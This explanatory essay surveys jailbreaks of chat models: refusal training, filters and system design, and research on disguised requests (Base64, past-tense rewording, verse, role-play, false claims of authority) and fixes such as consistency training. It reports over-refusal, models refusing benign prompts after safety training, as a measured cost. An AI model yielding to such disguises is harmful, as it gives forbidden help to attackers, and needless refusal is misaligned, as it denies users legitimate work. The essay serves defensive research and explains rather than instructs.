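# Which Jailbreaks of Language Models Can Be Closed by Training, and Which Need Filters or System Design

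## How a chat model refuses, and where a defence can sit

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Language models are programs that continue text, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer them as chat assistants (ChatGPT and Claude). The developers want these assistants to answer almost everything but decline a few kinds of request, such as help with making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Jailbreaks have circulated on social media since ChatGPT first appeared (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, *Jailbroken*, 2023), and developers have been fixing them ever since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the strongest current models, still calls them "an endemic issue for AI models".

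A developer who learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model, put a filter around it, or change the design of the surrounding system. Some jailbreaks still work after one of these fixes but not after another. To see why, it helps to know what happens between a user sending a message and an answer appearing.

### One message through the system

In a harmless hypothetical case, a bookseller runs a chat assistant that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a customer asks it who the murderer is.

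The software around the model stores the conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role: "system" for the bookseller's standing instructions, "user" for the customer, "assistant" for the model's earlier answers and, in many products, "tool" for results from a search or a database. A chat template joins this list into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments the model processes. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, describes a function that does this. Marker tokens show where each message begins and ends, and Hugging Face advises developers to register them as special tokens so that the software never splits them.

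The markers are only tokens, however. According to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, language models have no intrinsic special handling for roles. The model learns what a marker means in training. The bookseller's rule, the customer's question and a stranger's book review therefore arrive in one stream, and any priority the rule has over the review is a learned tendency.

An input filter can check the prompt before the model answers. OpenAI uses two tiers for GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier checks whether a message touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety policy decides whether to block it. Instead of blocking a prompt, Anthropic can add instructions to the system message during a conversation, which its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls response steering. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains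 that when a filter stops a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to an older, weaker model.

If the message gets through, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the sequence. This repeats until the software picks an end-of-turn marker. A refusal is generated the same way, with no separate step for deciding whether to answer. OpenAI attaches detectors to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each token). When the pattern of activations suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the stream to the user while a separate check examines the content.

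An output filter judges the answer before or while the user sees it. Checking both the prompt and the answer catches more than checking only one. On a deliberately hard test set in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the monitors flagged dangerous biology cases at a rate of 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for answers and 94.8% overall. The overall rate for cybersecurity was only 80.6%, so the monitors missed about one in five hard cases.

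The answer may also contain a tool call, which is text that ordinary software reads as an instruction to search the catalogue or send an email. That software sits outside the model, so it can block the call or ask the customer to confirm it, whatever the model has written.

The last kind of defence is account-level checks, which cover more than one conversation. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to find misuse that shows only in aggregate. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold and may restrict or ban them. Business customers who serve many people through one account can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that a ban need not affect everyone on the account. A bookseller might use the same kind of check to notice one customer asking about the last chapters of forty novels in an afternoon.

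### What refusal training changes

The best-known method for teaching a model to refuse is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's answers, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages that follow pretraining, the initial phase in which the model learns from a vast body of text. Developers can also teach refusal through worked examples and through adversarial training, in which they attack the model and train it on the attacks.

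The objective in the last step of RLHF has two parts. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly simplified, it is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the training collection 𝒟, *y* is an answer, π_θ is the model in training, and *r* is the reward model's score. The second term penalises how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, training tends to find answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) credits this form of the objective to Ouyang and colleagues (2022), and it remains the textbook form.

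The best possible solution has a simple shape:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the starting model toward high-reward responses. As an invented example, suppose the bookseller's model reveals the ending nine times in ten before refusal training, and the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for telling by ten times β. The odds in favour of telling shrink by a factor of about 22,000, so the model now reveals the ending roughly once in 2,450 answers. No finite reward reduces that probability to zero. If the customer words the question so that the reward model scores a spoiler almost as high as a refusal, and the gap is only β, the model still reveals the ending about three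 times in four.

Real training only approximates this solution, and only on the prompts in 𝒟. The objective has no term for other prompts, so the model's behaviour on them depends on how the training generalises. RLHF changes the model's output probabilities without adding a rule for the model to apply.

Changing the probability of a refusal can still help a great deal. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers, then tested it without its filters on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. It refused 98.2% of the most severe biology requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. The comparison favours the newer model because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so memorising known attacks cannot explain the whole gain.

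### Three kinds of fix

A training fix changes the model's weights, which changes how likely each answer is. The model can then use anything in the token sequence, including the full conversation and any hidden meaning it can decode, but it has no access to the user's other conversations unless someone adds them to the sequence. The changed weights apply to every request, so a fix for one jailbreak can also make the model refuse legitimate questions, which is called over-refusal.

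Filtering leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier, either a separate model or a small detector inside the main one, to determine whether to block a prompt or an answer. The classifier may receive the prompt, the answer, both together or the model's activations. It can stop or redirect an answer but cannot improve one. The practical advantage of filtering is that developers can respond quickly to a new attack. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and within about two weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

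An architectural measure changes how the model or the system around it works, such as what inputs the interface accepts, how it keeps sources apart, who has access, or what tools may do. Such a measure can work however the attacker words a request, because it doesn't need to judge the wording. If the bookseller never loads the last chapters of new novels into the catalogue, no phrasing will extract them from it. This fails for older novels, since the model may have learnt their endings in pretraining. Architectural measures also remove useful functions, and developers often limit this loss by restricting those functions only for some users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic released the version with fewer safeguards only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's access programme for vetted security defenders has a similar effect. Astra completes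 2.4% of tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit under standard access and 92% under the programme.

The kinds of defence overlap in practice. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary and switches it on for accounts that its monitoring rates as higher risk, so the account's risk rating determines which trained boundary applies.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts, as scored by a stated judge. In an early trial with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported a rate of 86% for an unguarded Claude model and 4.4% for the same model behind input and output classifiers.

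The number of attempts and the choice of judge both matter. If each answer is an independent draw, the invented model that reveals an ending once in 2,450 answers will reveal it to about one in three customers who each ask a thousand times. OpenAI therefore reports some results for a budget of *n* attempts and counts the defence as successful only if all *n* fail. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply to the forbidden request as a success and did not score its accuracy. A stricter judge checks whether the jailbroken model can still do the work. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best automated jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

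Success rates are also a poor measure of breadth. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as giving the ending of one particular novel, while a universal jailbreak uses one technique to unlock a whole class of forbidden requests. The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal depends on the test. Anthropic's first trial required one technique to extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none of 183 participants managed it in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. A public demonstration in February 2025 used eight questions and had 339 participants, and one entry produced a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal.

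Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, and for cyberattacks the reason seems sound. OpenAI argues that a serious intrusion takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needs a new trick for each one must work much harder and gets worse results. The argument is weaker where a single answer would do the damage. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by making breadth one of four scores, along with the capability gained, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily the technique can be found. Reviewers can also raise the final rating when one output is dangerous enough by itself.

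### Three grades of "closed"

When a company says it has "closed" a jailbreak, it can mean any of three things. Suppose a customer finds that the bookseller's assistant will name the murderer if asked for a crossword with the culprit's name as an answer.

- Closed to the reported prompt: the customer's exact crossword request now fails.
- Closed to variants: an anagram, a quiz, a crossword in Portuguese and the same trick with another novel fail too.
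- Closed to adaptive attack: a tester who knows how the defence works, and has a stated budget of, say, forty hours and 5,000 messages, gets almost no endings, while the assistant still discusses plots and characters with nearly everyone who asks.

The last grade needs its condition about over-refusal because an assistant could otherwise avoid revealing endings by refusing to discuss novels at all. It also needs a stated budget because developers don't expect absolute security. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model based on deep learning.

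GPT-5.6 shows how much the grades can differ. The universal jailbreak mentioned above succeeded on 10% of tasks against the filtered system, and on none after further mitigations. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate those specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones, so this counts only as closure to reported prompts.

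Two months later, GPT-6 Astra came closer to closing off jailbreaks. OpenAI reran old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of them, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. A search for new methods did find jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. Four outside firms found nothing that met OpenAI's severity criteria. On this evidence, Astra was closed to variants of known cyber attacks, but it had not been shown to be closed to adaptive attacks. Some of the robustness came with more refusals of benign requests. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99%.

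### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in prompt injection it is a third party who hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, a rival shop might plant an instruction in an online review for the assistant to email the customer's address to the shop. The customer has done nothing wrong, so checking the customer's account doesn't help, and the forbidden act (sending an email) may be one the assistant routinely performs for legitimate reasons.

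OpenAI also uses the term "prompt injection" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions. It calls this "direct" prompt injection and the third-party kind "indirect". The narrower sense, which covers only third-party attacks, is more useful here because a user and a third party control different parts of the token sequence. Training has made progress against third-party attacks but has not ended them. On a set of curated attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

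### The weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit

Sorted by weakness, jailbreaks and the closely related injections fall into seven classes:

- Unfamiliar forms, such as ciphers or rare languages, exploit mismatched generalisation: the model can read more kinds of text than its refusal training covered.
- Fiction, false authority and persuasion exploit competing objectives, setting the training to be helpful against the training to refuse.
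- Attacks on the opening words of an answer exploit the dependence of each token on those before it, so that an answer which starts by complying tends to continue that way.
- Long conversations, many examples and repeated attempts exploit the influence of accumulated context and the small probability of compliance that remains in every draw.
- Splitting harmful work into innocent-looking requests exploits checks that judge each request alone.
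- Text that passes itself off as another speaker exploits the single token sequence, in which roles are only a learned convention.
- Retraining exploits the fact that refusals reside in the weights, which anyone with access to them can change.

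## Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

The bookseller's assistant refuses a customer who asks for the murderer's name in plain English. The model may have seen enough Welsh, Morse code and rhyming couplets in pretraining to answer the same request in any of those forms. It may not refuse them, though, because refusal training covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining does. Wei and colleagues called this gap mismatched generalisation.

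The clearest example from Wei and colleagues was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. They tested 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 answered one when the requests were written plainly and eleven when they were encoded in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one of the encoded requests, but this was mostly because it failed to decode the text, and 29 of its 32 replies were unclear. The weakness therefore appeared only once a model was good enough to read Base64. GPT-4 still struggled with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues warned that a successor might be able to read it and so become vulnerable to requests written that way.

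They also found early evidence that training a model against one disguise can leave it open to others. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack they tried. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

### The past tense, and what it cost to fix

A simple rewording can get a harmful request past a model's refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, asking how people did something rather than how to do it. A language model produced 20 rewordings of each request, and the attack counted as successful if any of them drew a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as judge, the attack success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, and from 0% to 53% on Claude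 3.5 Sonnet. With a stricter second judge, the rates after rewording were 65% and 25%. Repeated attempts explain only part of the rise, since a single rewording worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time.

The future tense worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat questions about history as less harmful. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They also found that the attack worked best on topics such as hacking and fraud and worse on harassment and sexual content, where a few specific words are probably enough to trigger a refusal.

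Training against a different attack gave no protection. Rewriting requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate from 23% to 98% on R2D2, a model trained to resist optimised strings of adversarial text. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did little better. The success rate on o1-preview reached 78%, although its answers were often less specific. In the successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model then answered it as a question about history.

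Andriushchenko and Flammarion fixed this easily by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo (training it a little further) on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal. They mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. They then tested it on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 borderline requests that a model should answer.

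| Share of refusal examples in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples was enough to stop this jailbreak from working on new requests in the same form. But lowering its success rate from 24% to zero also made the model refuse more than a fifth of the borderline requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve this trade-off, which seems likely given how small the training set was.

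It is harder to know which disguises to train against. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusal training tends to carry over from one language to another, although attackers have also used rare languages successfully. Few people would have guessed that refusal training would often hold up better against a change of language than a change of tense. A developer who finds that a model refuses harmful requests in ten languages still knows little about whether it will refuse them in the past tense.

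### Repairing only the parts that react to tense

Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout the model, which may be one reason it also affects the model's responses to legitimate requests. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried a narrower fix that targeted attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another.

The researchers first compared requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with requests that it refused in both. This identified a small set of attention heads that played a part only when the jailbreak succeeded. Switching those heads off cut the success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points across four small open models, whereas switching off random heads cut it by only one or two points. They then trained a set of multipliers that scale parts of each head's output up or down, keeping the rest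 of the model frozen. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on refusals with the multipliers in place, then removed them. The idea is that if the mechanism the model usually uses to bypass refusal is weakened during training, the model will learn to refuse in a way that doesn't depend on that mechanism.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the method lowered the success rate of past-tense attacks from 42% to 8% and left general knowledge scores unchanged. Park and colleagues describe it as minimising over-refusal, but this is true only in comparison with other methods. The repaired model refused 66.8% of a set of deliberately difficult benign prompts, up from 28.9% before the repair.

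Comparing ASGuard with plain fine-tuning shows roughly how much targeting the heads helped. With 5% refusal examples in the fine-tuning mix, Llama ended at 21% attack success and 50.8% over-refusal, and with 30% it ended at 3% and 80.3%. A straight line between those two results gives about 72% over-refusal at ASGuard's level of attack success, which is around five points higher than ASGuard's over-refusal. The same rough calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives a difference of about 18 points. Targeting the heads therefore reduced over-refusal, but the trade-off between attack success and over-refusal remained.

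The repaired Llama also became more resistant to two attacks unrelated to tense, whose success rates fell from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 15%. Some of this may be because the model now refuses more requests of every kind. Deng, Yang and colleagues judge in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) that such methods mainly address localised vulnerabilities. The methods also need successful attacks to analyse, so they can only be used after someone has discovered the disguise.

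### Training the model to ignore the disguise

The fixes so far each teach the model to refuse harmful requests in one particular form. Consistency training instead aims to make the model respond the same way to a request regardless of its form. If the model already refuses the plain request, its own refusal can be the training target for the disguised version.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to jailbreaks as follows:

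1. Take a set of harmful requests in plain form.
2. Make disguised versions of each, for example by adding role-play, attaching adversarial text, or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones.
3. Run the model on both versions, and keep the pairs where it refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on the model.
4. Train the model, in one pass through the data, to give its answer to the plain request when it sees the disguised one.

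The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the standard one for learning from examples. Write *x* for the plain request, *x̃* for the disguised one, π_θ₀ for the model before training and π_θ for the model in training. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde x,\,y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x).$$

The old model generates the answer *y* from the plain request. The loss falls as the new model, given the disguised request, assigns a higher probability to each token of *y*.

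Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal activations instead of its words. This version penalises the squared distance between the activations *h* that the two prompts produce, averaged over layers *l* and over the token positions *t* that the prompts share at their ends:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The researchers had expected training on activations either to fail or to work much better than training on answers, since it constrains the model's computation directly. It worked, but less well against jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on answers cut attack success on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%, while training on activations cut it only to 52.2%. The evaluation mixed disguises from the training data with new ones, so memorisation could account for some of the gain.

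Training on answers, the stronger method, also made the model refuse more benign prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered 98.1% of a set of benign prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. It answered 73.1% after training on answers and 95.2% after training on activations. Irpan and colleagues did nothing to counter over-refusal in these runs, and they expect that adding benign examples would reduce it. The larger Gemma 3 model had a better tradeoff. Attack success fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of benign prompts it answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4%.

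One advantage of the method is that nobody has to write the refusals. If a developer changes its policy, the model's answers to plain requests change, and so do the training targets. Irpan and colleagues also expected a model's own fresh answers to make better targets than an older model's, but the evidence for jailbreaks was mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted somewhat fewer attacks when trained on its predecessor's answers than when trained on its own, but it answered more of the benign prompts.

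### Correcting the model on its own answers

In the procedure above, the model practises only on refusals recorded in advance. It gets no direct correction on the compliant answer that it would actually have begun. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this. At every training step the model writes its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores that answer token by token:

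$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

Suppose the model in training starts its answer with "Certainly", having given that word a probability of 60%, while the frozen copy gives it 0.1%. The penalty for that token is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 600, or about 6.4, and training lowers the word's probability. The penalties, summed over each answer and averaged over the model's own answers, form a KL divergence like the one in the RLHF objective, except that the reference model here sees the request without the disguise.

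Han and colleagues used only 100 harmful requests for training. To test the result, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. The table compares the original models with versions trained on recorded answers and versions trained on their own answers. It also shows scores on a mathematics test and a test of following instructions exactly.

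| Model | Version | Adaptive attack success | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 95% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | Recorded answers | 16.9% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | Own answers | 0% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 100% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | Recorded answers | 12.0% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | Own answers | 1.2% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Original | 94% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
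| | Recorded answers | 0% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | Own answers | 0% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

These results are striking for so little data, and they held up against an attacker that had trained against the finished defence. The title's claim of "minimal capability degradation" is harder to accept, because Qwen3-8B lost more than 21 points in mathematics and 19 on a test of graduate-level science, and all three models became worse at following instructions. The recorded-answer version of gpt-oss-20b had an attack success rate of zero, but that means little alone because the model could barely do other tasks.

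The main gap in the evidence is its narrow range of disguises. All the jailbreaks that Han and colleagues collected for training and testing were role-play or invented scenarios, with no ciphers, and their attacking model learnt from examples of the same kind. The experiment shows that a model can learn to ignore many unfamiliar stories around a request, but it did not test what happens when the request itself changes form.

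Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use a general formula that shows where this limit comes from:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\big].$$

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the same request, *f* is whatever the training compares (answers or activations, for example), and *d* measures the difference. The average covers the presentations the developer supplies, so, as with the RLHF objective, behaviour on anything else depends on how the training generalises.

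Experiments by Gautam and colleagues suggest that training generalises well to closely related cases and unevenly beyond them. In one experiment, the model began to answer as a particular person after a prompt listed innocuous biographical facts about them. After training on 200 pairs that all concerned Hitler, the model stopped adopting any of 44 personas, 43 of which were not in the training pairs. Training on jailbreak answers also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. But when they trained activations to prevent distressed-sounding replies after repeated rejection, the model became worse at refusing harmful requests.

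### Verse and the endless supply of disguises

By late 2025 developers had spent years training models against known jailbreaks. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as short poems and sent each one once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine providers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average success rate was 62%. To check that this did not depend on their skill as poets, they had a language model turn 1,200 standard test prompts into verse, and about 43% of those succeeded.

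Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and human annotators checked 600 of them. An answer counted as a success if the model willingly engaged with the harmful request, even if it gave no usable instructions, so the figures probably overstate how much real help an attacker would get. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Even so, requests written in a centuries-old literary form got past the safeguards of models that their makers had already hardened against other disguises.

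*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer harmful requests in verse because they fail to detect the poetic form. In Qwen3-14B, verse raised the attack success rate from 10.44% to 46.92%. Simple classifiers trained on the model's attention patterns could tell verse from prose almost perfectly, so the model did detect the form. The classifiers were much worse at predicting whether the model would give a harmful answer.

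They then changed one poetic device at a time in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. Removing the rhyme turned 5 of the 30 poems from successful attacks into refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers, but in those seven, making the prose rhyme had meant dropping an explicit word. Only moving the explicit vocabulary into the poems and out of the prose had a consistent effect. The sample is small and covers one model, but the result fits that of the past-tense attack, which was weakest on topics with telltale words. Refusal seems to depend partly on vocabulary, and if so, training on one more disguise may not remove that dependence.

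Mismatched generalisation doesn't fully explain attacks in verse either. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), which extends the work to stories, argues that fiction adds competing objectives to the unfamiliar style and that both mechanisms probably operate at once.

*Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that any harmful request can be paraphrased or encoded in endless ways without changing its meaning, because people can always invent another code. A safeguard blocks some of these versions and lets others through, and an attacker needs only one that gets through and that the model can still interpret. These versions also become more useful to attackers as models improve. When Goldstein and colleagues put encoded questions to three sizes of Llama 3.1, the smallest mostly could not process them, while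 the larger ones could and were less safe as a result.

Training may still work even though nobody can list every disguise, because a model can learn to handle an endless set from a finite number of examples. There are also endless ways to ask for a bomb recipe in plain English, and models refuse most of them without having seen each one. Success depends on whether training teaches the model to respond to the meaning of a request or to its familiar surface features.

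### Does safety have to be as capable as the model?

Wei and colleagues concluded from mismatched generalisation that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. Otherwise attackers will use whatever abilities the model has and the safeguard lacks. The argument is hard to dispute for a separate filter, since a filter that cannot read Base64 cannot judge a request written in it.

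For training, parity may be necessary, but it is not enough. A trained refusal is part of the model, so in principle it can use any of the model's abilities. GPT-4 could decode Base64 and still answered harmful requests written in it. Qwen3-14B recognized verse as verse, and o1-preview sometimes noted the possible harm before answering. These models had the ability that parity requires but did not use it to refuse.

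Consistency training partly fills this gap because it trains the model to respond to a disguised request according to its judgement of the plain one. The results of Han and colleagues suggest that this link can be strong within a family of disguises, even under determined attack. They also suggest that the safeguard need not be more capable than the model, since the teacher was a frozen copy of it. But the copy judged the requests in plain form, which is easier, and someone had to supply the pairs of plain and disguised requests.

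The supply of training examples could grow as the model becomes more capable. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude to invent their own disguises for requests. Claude came up with Base64, and GPT-4 produced Spanish with numbers and symbols in place of letters. A developer could pair harmful requests disguised in these ways with refusals, so a model able to read a new code would also help generate the examples that train it to refuse harmful requests in that code. GPT-6 Astra's gains against prompts from an unfamiliar attacker give some reason for optimism, though a wholly new kind of disguise may be harder to defend against.

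For codes, Goldstein and colleagues instead propose making the model always write out the decoded message, whatever the user's instructions. The harmful request would then appear in a form that refusal training already covers. This should suit ciphers better than poems, since a metaphor has no single correct decoding. Both approaches also depend on the model refusing the plain request. Irpan and colleagues had to filter their data because consistency training on a harmful request that the model already answers would teach it to answer the disguised versions too.

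## Fiction, false authority and persuasion

A customer who wants the murderer's name can also ask in plain English and give the assistant a reason to answer. She might request a scene in which a dying detective tells his apprentice how the case ended, or say that she edits the author's books. Wei and colleagues attributed such failures to competing objectives: developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and a prompt can make those aims conflict. Mismatched generalisation explains little here because the wording is familiar.

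To make a model helpful, developers reward it for following instructions closely, keeping a story consistent and staying in a role. Novelists and game studios want this behaviour, so developers cannot simply train it away.

### How one reward can outbid the other

An invented example with two rewards shows the mechanism. Suppose the bookseller's developer scores each answer *y* to a prompt *x* with

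$$R(x,y)=0.6\,H(x,y)+0.4\,S(x,y).$$

*H* measures how well the answer does what the customer asked, and *S* measures how well it follows the rule against spoilers. Both run from 0 to 10.

| Request | Answer | *H* | *S* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Names the murderer | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| | Declines politely and suggests similar books | 4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Scene with the dying detective | Writes the scene and names the murderer | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
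| | Declines to write the scene | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

The safety scores are the same for both requests. The scene makes naming the murderer a little more helpful and declining much less helpful, which is enough to reverse their ranking. If the starting model were equally likely to give either answer, the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective with β = 0.4 would reveal the ending about 2% of the time for the plain question and 97% of the time for the scene.

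If the developer swapped the weights to favor safety, declining the scene would score 6.4 and naming the murderer 4.0. But another customer might ask for an original detective story, and the safety scorer might wrongly score its ending as a spoiler and give the story only 3. Writing the story would then earn 5.8 and declining 6.4, so the model would refuse a harmless request that it would have fulfilled under the old weights.

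Developers use many more than two signals, but the example still shows the drawback of penalizing harmful answers more heavily. The heavier penalty also applies whenever the scorer mistakes an innocent request for a harmful one.

### Stories, roles and claims of permission

In nested fiction, a character inside one story tells or imagines another, and the forbidden material appears in the inner story. A persona attack instead gives the model a character who would answer. Sometimes the developer has already supplied the character, as with Darth Vader in the video game Fortnite, where staying in character was part of the product. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) excerpts an article in which the security researcher David Kuszmar recalls chatting with Vader until the character explained the steps for producing napalm.

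Training has worked fairly well against fiction. Claude v1.3 and the models that Han and colleagues trained for consistency both resisted role-play attacks. One would hope for this result if the model already classifies the plain request correctly and training only has to reduce the story's influence on its answer.

An output filter can also help, because its task is to check the model's text, not to play a character or please the user. A working recipe is the same recipe when a fictional character recites it. The filter can still misclassify a story, but the attacker has to get past a second system that was never rewarded for good storytelling.

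False claims of permission are harder to prevent by training. In *Summon a demon and bind it*, an interview study of people who attack language models, one participant said they got a chatbot past its content filter just by announcing an administrator's override. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, analysed logs of real attackers' conversations in August 2026 and found plain claims of permission more common than technical tricks. How often attackers try a method doesn't show how well it works, but the finding suggests that developers should not spend all their effort on exotic prompts.

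Some users who claim authority are telling the truth. A real editor and a liar can send the bookseller's assistant the same message. The model then computes the same probabilities for both, so no change to its weights can make it answer one and refuse the other. Training can teach it to ignore such claims, but then the editor doesn't get legitimate help. Training can instead teach it to give the claims limited weight, but this also helps the liar a little.

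System design can separate true claims of authority from false ones, because software can check a login before the model receives anything. OpenAI's access programme for vetted security defenders does this for cybersecurity work, where legitimate and malicious requests often look alike. The model then doesn't have to judge whether a stranger is telling the truth. Operators still have to vet people properly and protect their accounts from theft, but those problems are older and better understood.

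### Teaching the model the policy itself

Ordinary refusal training shows a model which answers score well and leaves it to infer the reasons. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced with its o-series reasoning models, teaches the reasons directly. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024):

1. Start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful. Give it a prompt together with the relevant part of the written safety policy, and let it reason about the policy before answering.
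2. Have a second model, which also has the policy, score the results, and keep the good ones.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the reasoning and answers that remain. It learns to recall the policy without having it in front of it.
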